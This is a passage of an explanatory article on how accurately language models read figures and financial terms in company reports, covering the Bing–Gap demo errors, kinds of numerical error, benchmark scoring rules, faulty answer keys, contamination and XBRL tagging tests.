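# How reliably frontier language models handle numbers and terms in financial text

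## What counts as a numerical or terminology error?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Investors, banks and accountants use them to find sales figures, summarise quarterly results and work out ratios from company reports. The models sometimes copy a number from the wrong column, mistake thousands for millions, or give an accounting term a meaning it does not have in the document. How often they make errors depends partly on how one defines an error, and the definition is less obvious than it may seem.

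### The Bing demonstration

In February 2023 Microsoft demonstrated a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. According to the South Western Times' *Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch demo*, the presenter, Yusuf Mehdi, opened the investor site of the clothing retailer Gap and asked for the "key takeaways" of Gap's third-quarter earnings release. Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, checked the chatbot's list of results against the release and found many of the figures wrong, as he reported in a blog post archived in the AI Incident Database as *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023).

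Gap Inc. (2022) had published most of these measures in two versions, a reported one that follows official accounting rules and an adjusted one that leaves out items the company regards as unusual. Gross margin is the share of sales left after the cost of the goods, and operating margin is the share left after running costs as well. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Measure | Bing's summary | Gap, reported | Gap, adjusted |
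|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 37.4%, "adjusted" | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Fall in merchandise margin (a component of gross margin) | 370 basis points | 480 basis points | 370 basis points |
| Operating margin | 5.9%, "adjusted" | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Earnings per share | $0.42, "adjusted" | $0.77 | $0.71 |

Bing's chatbot gave a real figure for Gap's gross margin, 37.4%, but mislabeled it. The chatbot said the figure was adjusted for an impairment charge (a write-down) on Gap's discontinued Yeezy line, when it is the margin before that adjustment.

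Brereton called the 5.9% operating margin "completely made up", and it appears nowhere in the release, but it can be reproduced from Gap's figures. Gap earned operating income of $186 million on sales of $4,039 million, after a $53 million impairment charge and an $83 million gain from selling a British distribution centre. Adding back only the impairment charge gives a margin of (186 + 53) / 4,039, or 5.9%. Gap's adjusted figure also removes the gain, which gives (186 + 53 − 83) / 4,039, or 3.9%. The match does not prove that the chatbot did this sum, and Bing's label also mentioned restructuring costs, for which Gap made no adjustment that quarter. If the number did come from this sum, the arithmetic was correct and the mistake was about what "adjusted" meant.

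There is no apparent calculation of this kind that gives $0.42. Bing described the figure as also adjusted for tax effects, but subtracting Gap's tax benefit of about $0.33 from the adjusted $0.71 gives $0.38.

Bing added that Gap had reaffirmed its forecast for fiscal 2022, with sales growth in the low double digits, an operating margin of about 7% and earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 per share. Gap had withdrawn its full-year outlook that August, according to Newsio, and warned in its November release that fourth-quarter sales could fall by a mid-single-digit percentage. The earnings range exactly matches Gap's adjusted forecast for fiscal 2021 (Gap Inc., 2021). The sales and margin forecasts in that release differ from Bing's, so a stale forecast explains at most part of the sentence.

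The people correcting the chatbot misused the same terms. Brereton gave the adjusted fall in merchandise margin as 480 basis points, but that was the reported fall; the adjusted fall was 370, as Bing had said. Slashdot carried a passage from The Verge that described the 3.9% operating margin as "including the impairment charge", which Gap had excluded. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, described Bing's full-year sales forecast as one for the coming quarter. Bing's 2023 model is obsolete, but researchers still find these kinds of errors in models from 2025 and 2026.

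### What a company report contains

Most US public companies must file an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, as the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K* explains. The quarterly equivalent is the 10-Q. An earnings release like Gap's is a shorter announcement to investors.

Three financial statements contain most of the numbers, and the SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) explains each one. The balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a single date. The income statement starts with sales over a period and subtracts costs in stages to reach net income, the "bottom line". The cash flow statement tracks money coming in and going out. The notes to the statements give accounting policies and further detail on matters such as taxes and pensions, and managers discuss the results in a narrative section.

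Companies also choose when their fiscal year starts. Gap's fiscal 2022 began at the end of January 2022 and ran into 2023. The income statement in its November release has four columns, covering 13 weeks and 39 weeks in each of two years. It shows operating income of $186 million for the latest 13 weeks. Two columns to the right, it shows a loss of $39 million for the latest 39 weeks, written as (39) because brackets mean a negative number.

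Official US figures follow generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. Adjusted figures are non-GAAP measures, which each company defines for itself. Gap Inc. warns investors that its non-GAAP measures have "no standardized meaning" and may differ from similarly named measures at other companies. Readers therefore need a table near the end of the release to know what "adjusted operating margin" means for that quarter, because general knowledge of finance isn't enough. Even ordinary terms can differ in meaning: the SEC guide gives "gross margin" as another name for gross profit, an amount in dollars, but Gap uses it for a percentage of sales.

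A printed figure means little without its row, column and heading. XBRL, a machine-readable format for company filings, tags each number with its concept (such as net sales), unit, scale and period, so software doesn't have to find "in millions" or the date elsewhere on the page. Markelevich (2025) found that scale errors almost disappeared when a model received XBRL data instead of plain text.

### The errors in a worked example

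Suppose an invented company, Marlow Tools, publishes this extract from its income statement. Its fiscal 2025 ended on January 31, 2026.

| $ in thousands | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Net sales | 150,000 | 140,000 |
| Cost of goods sold | 87,000 | 84,000 |
| Gross profit | 63,000 | 56,000 |
| Operating expenses | 66,000 | 52,000 |
| Operating income (loss) | (3,000) | 4,000 |

A scale error is an answer with the right digits but the wrong magnitude, such as "$150,000" when net sales were $150 million. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test built from the annual reports of large US companies, describes the same error in models that return "$150" for $150 million.

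The answer "$140 million" would be a period error, because it comes from the right row but the wrong year. This mistake is easy to make because Marlow's fiscal 2024 ended in 2025, although eleven of its months fell in 2024. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) gives a real case from a Bank of America quarterly filing. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download, was asked for the net change in derivatives over the nine months to September 30, 2025. It correctly quoted the relevant line, which holds four figures, but answered −2,874 (in millions) instead of 3,145, which was in another column.

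If the question is about operating income and the model returns $63 million, it has made a line-item error, since that figure is gross profit. If it returns a profit of $3 million, it has dropped the brackets that mark a loss and made a sign error. Sign errors can be hard to judge. Gap's cash flow statement shows property purchases as (577), because cash left the company, while the text of the same release gives capital expenditures as $577 million. Nandula left signs out of the grading because companies display negatives so inconsistently. *FinChain* (2025), a test of step-by-step financial calculation, marked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrong for computing a change as new minus old where the reference answer used old minus new. I think most accountants would agree that whether this is an error depends on whether the question had fixed the convention.

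Another error is to confuse a change in percentage points with a relative change. Marlow's gross margin was 56,000 / 140,000, or 40%, in fiscal 2024 and 63,000 / 150,000, or 42%, in fiscal 2025. It rose by 2 percentage points, or 200 basis points, which is a relative rise of 5% because 2 is 5% of 40. "The margin rose by 2%" is a percentage error, since a 2% rise from 40% would reach only 40.8%.

A terminology error gives a term a meaning it does not have in the document, and it can look like any of these errors. "Net sales" means sales after returns and discounts. A model that took it to mean sales after the cost of goods would answer $63 million, and a scorer looking only at the number would record a line-item error. Sometimes the document itself uses the wrong term. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that calls a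 price-to-earnings ratio a price-to-book ratio. The first compares a share's price with the company's profit per share, and the second compares it with the company's net assets per share.

Researchers define these errors differently. *FinChain* classes a model's rounding of 175.5 credits down to 175 as a "Unit / Precision" error, though it is not a scale error as defined here. Zhang and colleagues count any output that contradicts or misrepresents the supplied document as a hallucination, including a wrong calculation from correctly copied figures. Counts of "unit errors" or "hallucinations" from two studies may therefore cover different kinds of mistakes.

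### Where a wrong answer comes from

A model can give the same wrong number for different reasons. If a user asks about Marlow's sales without supplying a document, the model can answer only from memory, meaning whatever its parameters retain from training. That memory cannot contain figures from a report published after training. Zhang and colleagues call errors made from memory extrinsic and errors that contradict a supplied document intrinsic. They are more concerned with intrinsic errors, because so much financial work depends on recent or private figures.

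A 10-K is long, and an analyst may have hundreds of them, so many systems use retrieval. They split the documents into passages, score each passage against the question and give the model only the best matches. The scoring may rely on shared keywords, on a numerical representation of meaning, or on both. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided 2,472 SEC filings into 15,311 passages. If retrieval leaves out the passage with Marlow's fiscal 2025 figures but includes the fiscal 2024 passage, the model may copy "$140 million" perfectly and still be wrong. The answer looks as if the model misread the period, but the error happened in retrieval, before the model read anything.

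To tell the two apart, Jiang and colleagues ran their models both with the correct passages and with passages chosen by a retrieval system. As another check, Nandula included questions whose answers were deliberately left out of the supplied pages, so the only correct response was "not found".

The Bing case shows how hard it is to identify the cause of an error from the published output alone. Mehdi had the release open, so the mislabelled gross margin looks like a reading error. But the $1.60 to $1.75 forecast could have come from the model's memory or from an old page that the search engine fetched.

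### Two meanings of robustness

People who ask whether a model is robust with financial text may want to know how rarely it makes errors when the document is correct, or how well it copes when the document contains errors.

If a typist at Marlow enters the fiscal 2025 cost of goods sold as 78,000 instead of 87,000 and changes nothing else in the table, a model that copies gross profit from its row still gets $63 million. A model that calculates gross margin from sales and costs gets 72,000 / 150,000, or 48%, without making an arithmetic error. A more useful response would point out that sales minus costs does not equal the printed gross profit. A model that repeats 78,000 when asked for the cost of goods sold has not hallucinated, since the source supports the statement, but it still gives the user a false number.

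*FAITH* tests the first kind of robustness. Zhang and colleagues set out to exclude cases where a document contradicts itself, reasonably, because a model should not lose marks for trusting the correct table over a mistaken sentence. A benchmark by He and colleagues does the opposite and plants errors for models to find, such as a claim of 10.9% growth in text above a table showing 5.7%. *FinVerBench* (2026) alters figures in financial statements so that, for example, a stated yearly change no longer equals the difference between the two years. Tests of this second kind need sound documents as well as faulty ones, because a model that reported an error in every document would catch all the planted errors but be useless as a checker.

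## How are these errors measured?

To test any kind of robustness, researchers need a rule for deciding which answers are right. Most score each model's answers against a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The rule they choose can change the result a great deal. In Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.8% when only the exact number counted as correct and 44.5% when any number within 10% of it did.

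### Exact match and numeric tolerance

An exact-match scorer ignores differences of format, such as the comma in 1,500, and accepts only the number in the answer key. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) scores answers this way on FinQA, a 2021 set of calculation questions about company reports. The method takes little effort and leaves little to dispute, but it can penalise a harmless rounding as heavily as a scale error. For example, Daloopa's answer key gives the 2022 adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) of YDUQS, a Brazilian education company, as 1,458.7 million reais, so xAI's Grok 4 got no credit for answering 1,459 million. Exact match also ignores how a model reached its answer, so a model gets full credit even if it recalls the figure from training instead of reading it, or makes two mistakes that cancel out.

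Graders usually allow for rounding by setting a tolerance, which accepts any answer within, say, 1% or 10% of the answer key. A tolerance also accepts some errors that have nothing to do with rounding. Gemini's answer to the YDUQS question was 1,543.9 million instead of 1,458.7 million, which is 5.8% too high and would pass at 10%. Figures from the wrong period are the most likely to pass, because many company figures change slowly. If a model gives Marlow Tools' fiscal 2024 sales of $140 million instead of the $150 million for fiscal 2025, its answer is 6.7% too low and also passes at 10%.

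Percentages complicate scoring because the scorer has to decide whether 0.05, 5 and 5% are the same answer. *FinanceReasoning* (2025), which corrected problems in four public test sets, gives an example of scoring loose enough to treat 0.01, 10 and 1% as equal.

### FAITH's matching rule

Zhang and colleagues' *FAITH* replaces the fixed tolerance with one that depends on how precise the two numbers are. Suppose the true value is $1,230 million and a model answers "$1.2 billion". The scoring program converts both to base units, 1,230,000,000 and 1,200,000,000. It then finds the precision of each number, meaning the place value of its last nonzero digit, which is ten million for the true value (the 3) and a hundred million for the answer (the 2). The program rounds both numbers to the coarser precision, a hundred million. Both become 1.2 billion, so they match.

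The last step checks units other than scale words. Every unit in the true value must also appear in the answer, so "1.2 billion" without a currency would fail, though "$", "USD" and "dollars" count as the same unit.

| Answer | Its precision | Coarser precision | True value, rounded | Answer, rounded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | 100 million | 100 million | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Pass |
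| $1.3 billion | 100 million | 100 million | 1.2 billion | 1.3 billion | Fail |
| $1,230 | 10 | 10 million | 1.23 billion | 0 | Fail |
| $1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | Pass |

The text specifies the coarser precision, but the pseudocode divides by a variable called p_min, which suggests the finer one. With the finer precision, "$1.2 billion" would fail.

The rule catches the scale error in "$1,230", but vague answers pass too easily. "$1 billion" would match any true value from just over $500 million to just under $1.5 billion, so a model could nearly double a figure of $510 million and still pass. A round true value can also make the rule too lenient. If a company's sales were exactly $200 million, the program would treat that as rounded to the nearest hundred million. A model that made a period error and returned the previous year's $231 million would then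 pass.

### Counting supported facts

A summary of an earnings release may contain thirty figures, so a single right-or-wrong mark for the whole summary is not very informative. Researchers can instead split the text into separate claims and count how many the sources support. Under the checking instructions in *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which follow this approach, an AI agent compares each claim's company, period, units and scope with a source. The agent must state the specific conflict before marking a claim as contradicted, and must leave a claim unresolved if it can't find a source.

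The count gives every claim equal weight. A summary of Marlow's results that makes nine correct statements but turns the $3 million operating loss into a profit would score 90%. If it left out the loss, it would score 100%. The total also depends on how the checker splits the text, since "sales rose from $140 million to $150 million" could be one claim or three.

To catch omissions, some researchers write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, and score each answer by the share of those points it covers. With a plain count like this, a false statement about something outside the list does not lower the score.

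Neither count shows whether the model used the right evidence. FinRank, one of the benchmarks in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, counts an answer only if it is correct and the model cites at least one supporting passage. A model could still meet this condition by citing one supporting passage among several irrelevant ones.

### Human graders and model judges

A human expert can recognise an unexpected but valid answer that a fixed rule would miss. But people are slow and expensive, and they make the same kinds of mistakes as the models. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a human baseline of 82.8% accuracy on questions about company reports. It notes that annotators easily confuse one division's figures with the whole company's, which is a line-item error.

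Expert graders sometimes disagree with each other. In Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which covers finance and law, two experts gave the same verdict 79.6% of the time. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, agreed with the experts 80.2% of the time. The judge therefore agreed with experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but in both comparisons about one verdict in five differed.

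*FinTrace* (2026) reports agreement on the quality of final answers as 0.567 between the human graders and 0.720 between the judge and the human consensus, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's figure is higher, but the two are not directly comparable because they come from different statistics. A consensus also smooths out the quirks of individual graders, which makes it easier to match than one person's opinion.

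Model judges agree with human experts more closely when answers can be checked against a definite result. *QuantEval* (2026) compared automatic grades with those of experts and found over 95% agreement on 200 questions with definite answers, against 88.5% on 100 open-ended ones. For calculations, most of the disagreement came from rounding and number formats. In *FinLFQA* (2025), scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated at 0.807 with those of finance-trained annotators on whether the numbers were right, but at only 0.630 on whether the report supported the claims. Detecting a hallucination requires the second judgement. The comparison covered only 50 answers.

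The measured error rate depends heavily on the judge's instructions. A finance prompt in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) instructs the judge to take the first unambiguous number that appears to answer the question and to require an exact match unless the question specifies rounding. Under the first rule, a judge could pass a response that starts with the right figure but later gives a wrong one as its final answer.

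Researchers often check a judge's "right" verdicts or its "wrong" verdicts, but not both. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) reviewed all 524 answers their judge had marked wrong and found that 13 were right. They did not check the roughly 3,500 answers the judge had marked right. If 2% of those were wrong, the judge would have missed about 70 errors.

### Daloopa's retrieval benchmark

Daloopa, a company that sells financial data, asked five chatbots 500 questions through their ordinary web apps. The answer to each question was a single figure that a company had published. The chatbots could search the web, and they ran on 2025 models that their makers have since replaced. Daloopa also tested a version of Claude connected to Daloopa's database.

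| System | Exact match | Within 10% | "Ambiguous" errors | Rounding or format errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1 with Daloopa's database | 91.6% | 96.6% | 12 | 18 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5 Thinking) | 64.2% | 85.2% | 62 | 76 |
| Grok 4 | 57.2% | 80.1% | 85 | 80 |
| Perplexity Finance | 34.2% | 66.5% | 180 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 79.2% | 73 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.8% | 44.5% | 351 | 47 |

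The winning system looked up its answers in a database owned by the company that set the questions, and the reference answers link to the same company's data. The 91.6% result is good evidence that Claude could query the database but weaker evidence that the database is accurate, because a mistake in it could appear in both Claude's answer and the reference answer.

The two accuracy columns can't have the same denominator. Claude without the database gave no answer to 159 of the 500 questions, so it can't have answered more than about 68% correctly, yet its score for answers within 10% of the correct figure is 79.2%. Daloopa must have left at least some unanswered questions out of the within-10% scores, so accepting rounded figures can't explain all of Claude's large gain between the columns.

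Across the six systems, Daloopa attributes 49% of the errors to "ambiguous question handling", about a quarter to rounding or formatting, 15% to refusals and 11% to the wrong period. Gemini made 351 of the 763 errors in the ambiguous group. Without Gemini, that group's share of all errors falls to 37%.

It is harder to tell how many of these errors were the models' fault. Daloopa calls an error ambiguous when the model chooses an interpretation that doesn't fit Daloopa's own labelling instructions, so a reasonable reading of a loose question can count as wrong. But the group also includes wrong answers to specific questions, such as Gemini's 1,543.9 million for YDUQS, where the question named the company, year, measure and currency. The rounding group includes Grok's harmless 1,459 million as well as misplaced decimals and sign errors. A refusal may even be the best available response, as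 when Claude gave the unadjusted EBITDA for YDUQS, labelled it correctly and said that it couldn't find the adjusted figure.

Even the period errors are open to doubt. Daloopa asked for the overseas building backlog of Hazama Ando, a Japanese construction company, at the end of fiscal 2022. The answer key gives 10,969 million yen. Grok answered 14,569 million, citing results for the year to March 31, 2023, and Daloopa classed this as the fiscal 2023 figure. But Kim and Huang, who work for Daloopa, write that its database names fiscal years by the year they start in, so fiscal 2022 runs from April 2022 to March 2023. By that convention, Grok used the right year. Including the closing date in the question would have removed the ambiguity.

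Fiscal years probably explain more of the errors than the 11% suggests. ChatGPT scored 42.4% on the 170 questions about companies whose fiscal year differs from the calendar year, which implies about 75% on the rest. It got 98 of those 170 questions wrong, but at most 41 of its errors in the whole test can have been labeled as period errors. Some of the 98 may be due to documents that were hard to find, but others look like period errors that were labeled as something else.

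*FinRetrieval*, Daloopa's follow-up, tested newer models on questions written with the source page in view, to make the period clear. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with the database, scored 90.8%. Kim and Huang traced 29 of its 46 errors to confusion over periods. They blamed the database's undocumented labels, because the model had understood the questions but requested the wrong year. The user still gets a wrong answer in these cases, but better database documentation might prevent many of them without changing the model.

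### Wrong answer keys

A mistake in the answer key can cause a correct answer to be counted as an error. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 errors on FinQA and attributed 7 to faulty reference answers or questions. Such faults matter more as models improve. If 2% of the key is wrong, the measured error rate rises only slightly for a model that actually errs on 20% of questions, but roughly doubles for one that errs on 2%.

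The makers of Financial Touchstone, the test used in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, first ran some models on it and reviewed every answer that the judge marked wrong. They corrected the human annotation where it was wrong. This check is sensible, but it misses any wrong reference answer that the models happened to match.

The most detailed public criticism of an answer key concerns FrontierFinance, a set of 220 research questions from Samaya AI, which sells AI tools to investors. Finance experts wrote its 11,543 rubric points (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026, *FrontierFinance*), and three model judges vote on whether an answer satisfies each point. The Agentic Analyst, a newsletter by a former hedge fund analyst who competes with Samaya, examined every question and found faults in 163 of the 220 keys. It judged 75 of these faulty enough to make a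 correct answer fail.

Several of the faults are the very errors that such tests should catch in models:

- A question about Molson Coors asks for the volume of beer sold, but 52 of the 53 essential data points in the key concern net sales. This is a line-item error.
- A question dated October 9, 2025 asks for Simon Property Group's debt as of the latest reported quarter. All 64 points use the quarter to March 31, although the report for the June quarter was due in August.
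- A third key gives two makers of cash machines 27% and 32% of a $25.29 billion market, or about $15 billion between them. The same key puts their actual revenue from that business at $2.6 billion each.

Because a competitor has a motive to find fault, the newsletter's author had two models from rival companies recheck 73 of the flagged keys, mixed with 20 that had seemed sound, without telling them which were which. Both models found problems in 67 of the 73 and in 5 of the 20. They agreed much less on severity. GPT-5.6 Sol marked 54 of the 73 keys as ones that would fail a correct answer, Claude Opus 5 marked 29, and both marked only 26 of the same keys. On a cautious reading, about 12% of the 220 keys are seriously defective, which is well below the headline 74% but still enough to affect a close ranking.

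The critique also points out that every system scored worse in the categories with more faulty answer keys. That is weak evidence, because there are only six categories and open-ended questions are hard both to answer and to write keys for.

Samaya does not appear to have replied directly, but its paper addresses some of the same issues. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues concede that two analysts might give different, equally valid answers to some questions, but argue that these differences average out over many questions. Averaging reduces random disagreement, but it can't correct an answer key that uses the wrong quarter or remove a consistent preference for one way of analysing a company. Samaya also keeps about 4,300 more questions from the same process for internal development, so its own system could have an advantage on the public questions.

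### Small samples

Even with a perfect key, a score depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test. A confidence interval gives a rough idea of how much. For a proportion *p* of correct answers to *n* questions, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The best system in *FinRetrieval* answered 90.8% of 500 questions correctly (*p* = 0.908, *n* = 500). The standard error is √(0.908 × 0.092 / 500) = 0.0129, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.025, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 88.3% to 93.3%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.6%, a difference of one question, which is too small to tell which system is better. With 50 questions, the margin would be 8 points either way.

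Many rankings depend on gaps of this size. On November 19, 2026, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 69.47% and Gemini 4 Carbon eighth with 67.16%. Kim and Huang's margin of error for a score of about 70% on 500 questions is 4 points. Researchers can detect somewhat smaller gaps by comparing two models question by question, but a ranking alone doesn't provide that comparison.

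A long rubric can make a sample look larger than it is. *DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) graded 21 long tasks on an average of 84 points each, for a total of nearly 1,800 points. But the points aren't independent, because a model that starts a task from the wrong figure may lose many of them at once. The top four systems were statistically indistinguishable.

The same caution applies to FrontierFinance, whose 11,543 points belong to only 220 questions. In *frontier finance*, Samaya AI described the set as large enough for statistically significant comparisons and reported 50.8% for its own system and 49.2% for Claude Fable 5, without margins of error. The Agentic Analyst objected that a gap of 1.6 percentage points from single runs could be noise, since the same model can answer differently each time. Samaya AI (2026) also reported 56% for a higher-effort version of its system. That lead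 of nearly 7 percentage points over Claude Fable 5 is harder to attribute to chance, but more runs would not correct the faults in the answer key.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, and the score then partly measures memory. Financial tests are especially exposed because listed companies publish their reports and many websites repeat the figures. A model may have memorised a company's 2023 sales even if the test itself was not in its training data. *FAITH*, for instance, blanks out numbers in annual reports filed in 2024, and models released in 2025 could have been trained on the complete sentences. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues write that memorisation already distorts results on older finance tests, and they expect it to affect their own test as new models are trained on later data.

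Models that can search the web may find an answer that did not exist on the date of the question. One FrontierFinance question, dated September 2024, is about the market implications of each possible outcome of that year's US election. According to the Agentic Analyst, the public testing software gives models live web access and tells them that the date is March 1, 2026. Samaya's paper says instead that every system was given the question's own date and told to work from it, and that the set contains no forecasting questions. For its own system, Samaya also blocked material in its internal index that was dated after the question. Systems without such a block could still find later events in their search results, despite the instruction.

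Researchers can reduce contamination by using reports published after a model's training ended, or by changing the numbers in a document so that a remembered answer is wrong. They can also keep the questions secret. Vals AI lists its Finance Agent test as proprietary, but Daloopa and Samaya published theirs in full, so future models may train on them. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a test for mistakes. The Agentic Analyst could find the mistake about Molson Coors only because Samaya had published the key.

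## Do leading models understand financial terms?

Leading models can define most financial terms. They make more mistakes when they have to work out which of a term's several meanings a filing or question uses. Early tests mostly measured whether models could define terms, because the questions came without a document.

### Definitions and abbreviations

In *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, Kang and Liu (2023) asked models to expand 192 abbreviations from a Wikipedia list, name the companies behind 1,215 stock symbols and explain 160 terms that few people look up. The models also had to recall the high and low prices of 70 shares on four dates in 2022, a total of 560 prices.

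OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, expanded 82.5% of the abbreviations correctly. The terms' Wikipedia pages supported 81.1% of the facts in its explanations. A true statement missing from the term's page would have counted against the model.

GPT-4 named the right company for 90.4% of the stock symbols it answered, but it declined 42.3% of the questions, so it was right on about 52% of the full list (0.577 × 0.904). GPT-3.5's score falls from 87.7% to about 38% when calculated the same way. Both models declined every question about share prices. Declining was clearly the better response, since two versions of Meta's Llama 2 answered most of those questions, got none exactly right and were off by more than $6,000 on average.

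Kang and Liu illustrate GPT-4's mistakes with the abbreviation TIF. The model expanded it as "Time in Force", but the answer key has "Tax Increment Financing". Both are real financial terms. Time in force sets how long a share order stays open. Tax increment financing lets a city pay for development out of the extra property tax it expects the development to bring in. Kang and Liu say the first meaning is not the usual one, but a stockbroker would probably think of it first.

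The question gave GPT-4 no context for choosing a meaning except that the abbreviation came from finance. There was no document for its answer to contradict, so the answer was not a terminology error as defined here. A test like this partly measures whether a model's first guess matches the entry on the list. The scoring also required the key's exact phrase to appear in the answer, so "tax increment finance" would have failed.

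GPT-4 missed about 34 of the 192 abbreviations, and it is unclear how many of those errors were as debatable as TIF. Some of the smaller models made clear errors. Llama 2, for example, expanded PPI, which usually means producer price index, as "Price To Book Ratio".

Llama 2 did much better on financial terms when it was given passages from Wikipedia. The 13-billion-parameter chat version rose from 75.0% to 93.4% on abbreviations, overtaking GPT-4, which was given no passages. The abbreviations also came from Wikipedia, so the passages probably contained the answers.

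Scores were much lower on a later abbreviation test. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) describe finance models that their company, Dragon LLM, trained from existing open-weight models. They asked each model what an abbreviation stood for, without mentioning finance. The five original models correctly expanded 38–47% of the English abbreviations and 17–29% of the French ones. Extra training on financial text raised those ranges to 48–52% and 28–37%.

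The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 74.8% on Kang and Liu's list, and Llama 3.1, a newer model ten times as large, scored 47% on Dragon LLM's. The second list was probably harder, and a prompt that doesn't mention finance leaves more meanings open, so the lower score doesn't show that models got worse. After the extra training, all five models scored close to 50% in English, although the largest had almost nine times as many parameters as the smallest. This could be because about half the list consisted of ambiguous or very rare abbreviations, but Caillaut and colleagues don't break down the errors.

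Models score much higher on multiple-choice questions, which remove most of the ambiguity. In *FinTral*, Bhatia, Nagoudi and colleagues (2024) took 1,129 terms from the website Investopedia and asked models to pick the right definition of each from four similar ones. ChatGPT chose correctly 95% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo, which could also retrieve documents, did so 98% of the time. Random guessing would score 25%. The paper calls this score a "hallucinations index", but it measures only how often models choose correctly, so higher is better.

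In a second test, Bhatia and colleagues had three models answer 150 questions about financial terms in their own words. Two people with finance backgrounds graded the answers, and they rated GPT-4's answers fully correct most often and ChatGPT's least often. Models from 2023 already scored 95% or more on the multiple-choice version, so it leaves little room to distinguish current models.

Exam questions about concepts are harder. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) draws on practice material for investment analysts and Chinese accountants. One category tests the meaning of a term in a particular situation, such as "rolldown return" for a bond. Five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored between 75% and 82% on the English questions in this category.

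These scores are only a rough guide. The category has 62 English questions, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the five models can't be ranked. Oddly, none of their scores, including GPT-5.1-mini's 82.14%, matches a whole number of correct answers out of 62. XuanYuan3-70B, a finance model in the same table, has a score that does, since 77.42% is 48 out of 62.

### Linking figures to official concepts

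Terms in a filing appear in context, and XBRL tags provide an answer key. The concept in each tag usually comes from an official list called a taxonomy. In *FinTagging*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) collected 142 10-Ks containing 261,457 tagged figures and tested whether models could work out the tags from the text and tables alone.

In the first stage of the test, a model finds every figure in a sentence or table and sorts it into one of five types: an amount of money, a percentage, a number of shares, an amount per share or some other count. In the second, a search program picks the 200 concepts, out of 17,688 in the taxonomy, whose meanings seem closest to each figure, and the model links the figure to one of them. When three models had to do everything in one step, with no shortlist, all three scored zero.

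The first stage uses a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted figures that are correct) and recall (the share of the real figures that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, had a precision of 58.9% and a recall of 84.3%, for an F1 of 69.3%. In the second stage, it linked only 18.9% of figures to the right concept. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an F1 of 54.0% and linked 18.3% of figures correctly.

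An early version of the paper had a similar gap, with best scores of 72% for extraction and 17% for linking, according to *Beyond the Hype* (Turner, 2025). Turner, who runs XBRL International, the organisation behind the format, took the linking score to mean that models guess a fact's meaning wrongly at least 83% of the time.

The latest version of *FinTagging* suggests that this judgment is too harsh. The search program put the correct concept among the 200 candidates for only about 33% of figures, so the model could not be right on the rest. DeepSeek-V3 therefore chose correctly in about 57% of the cases where it could (18.9 / 33). The search found the right concept less than 30% of the time for figures in tables, compared with more than 65% for those in sentences.

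But a further experiment suggests that the model also chooses badly. When Wang and colleagues made sure that the right concept was among the candidates, DeepSeek-V3 still scored only 21.4%. If it kept its earlier successes, it got only about 4% (2.5 / 67) of the cases right where the correct concept had previously been missing. That would mean the figures the search program missed were far harder than the ones it found, and the paper doesn't explain why they would be. Both the search and the choice probably cause many errors, but it is hard to tell how many each causes.

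Linking is harder than ordinary reading because the concepts are so similar. An investor can read the number in a balance sheet row labelled "Cash", but to tag it, a model has to decide whether the row also includes short-term investments that are nearly as good as cash, amounts due from banks, or money that the company isn't free to spend. The answer may be in a note many pages away, but the test supplies only the sentence or part of the table around the figure. The answer key accepts only one concept, so a near miss scores the same as a wild guess. Many of the wrong links would therefore not mislead an investor the way confusing revenue with profit would.

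Much weaker models do well when they have a shorter list of tags and some training. In *XBRLTagRec*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to describe the concept a figure should be tagged with. A search program then finds the ten closest official descriptions, and GPT-3.5 compares them over several rounds and picks the one that wins most often. The system's first choice was right 86.2% of the time. It had 2,794 tags to choose from instead of 17,688, worked on sentences instead of tables, and had seen many labelled examples. Rare tags were still difficult. The F1 score was 50.5% when every tag counted equally, regardless of frequency.

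Better search might also help with the full list. *FinAuditing* (2025), a related benchmark, splits the taxonomy into entries that each record how a concept relates to others, such as revenue to gross profit. Newer models may also do better at linking than *FinTagging* found, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both date from 2024.

### Core earnings

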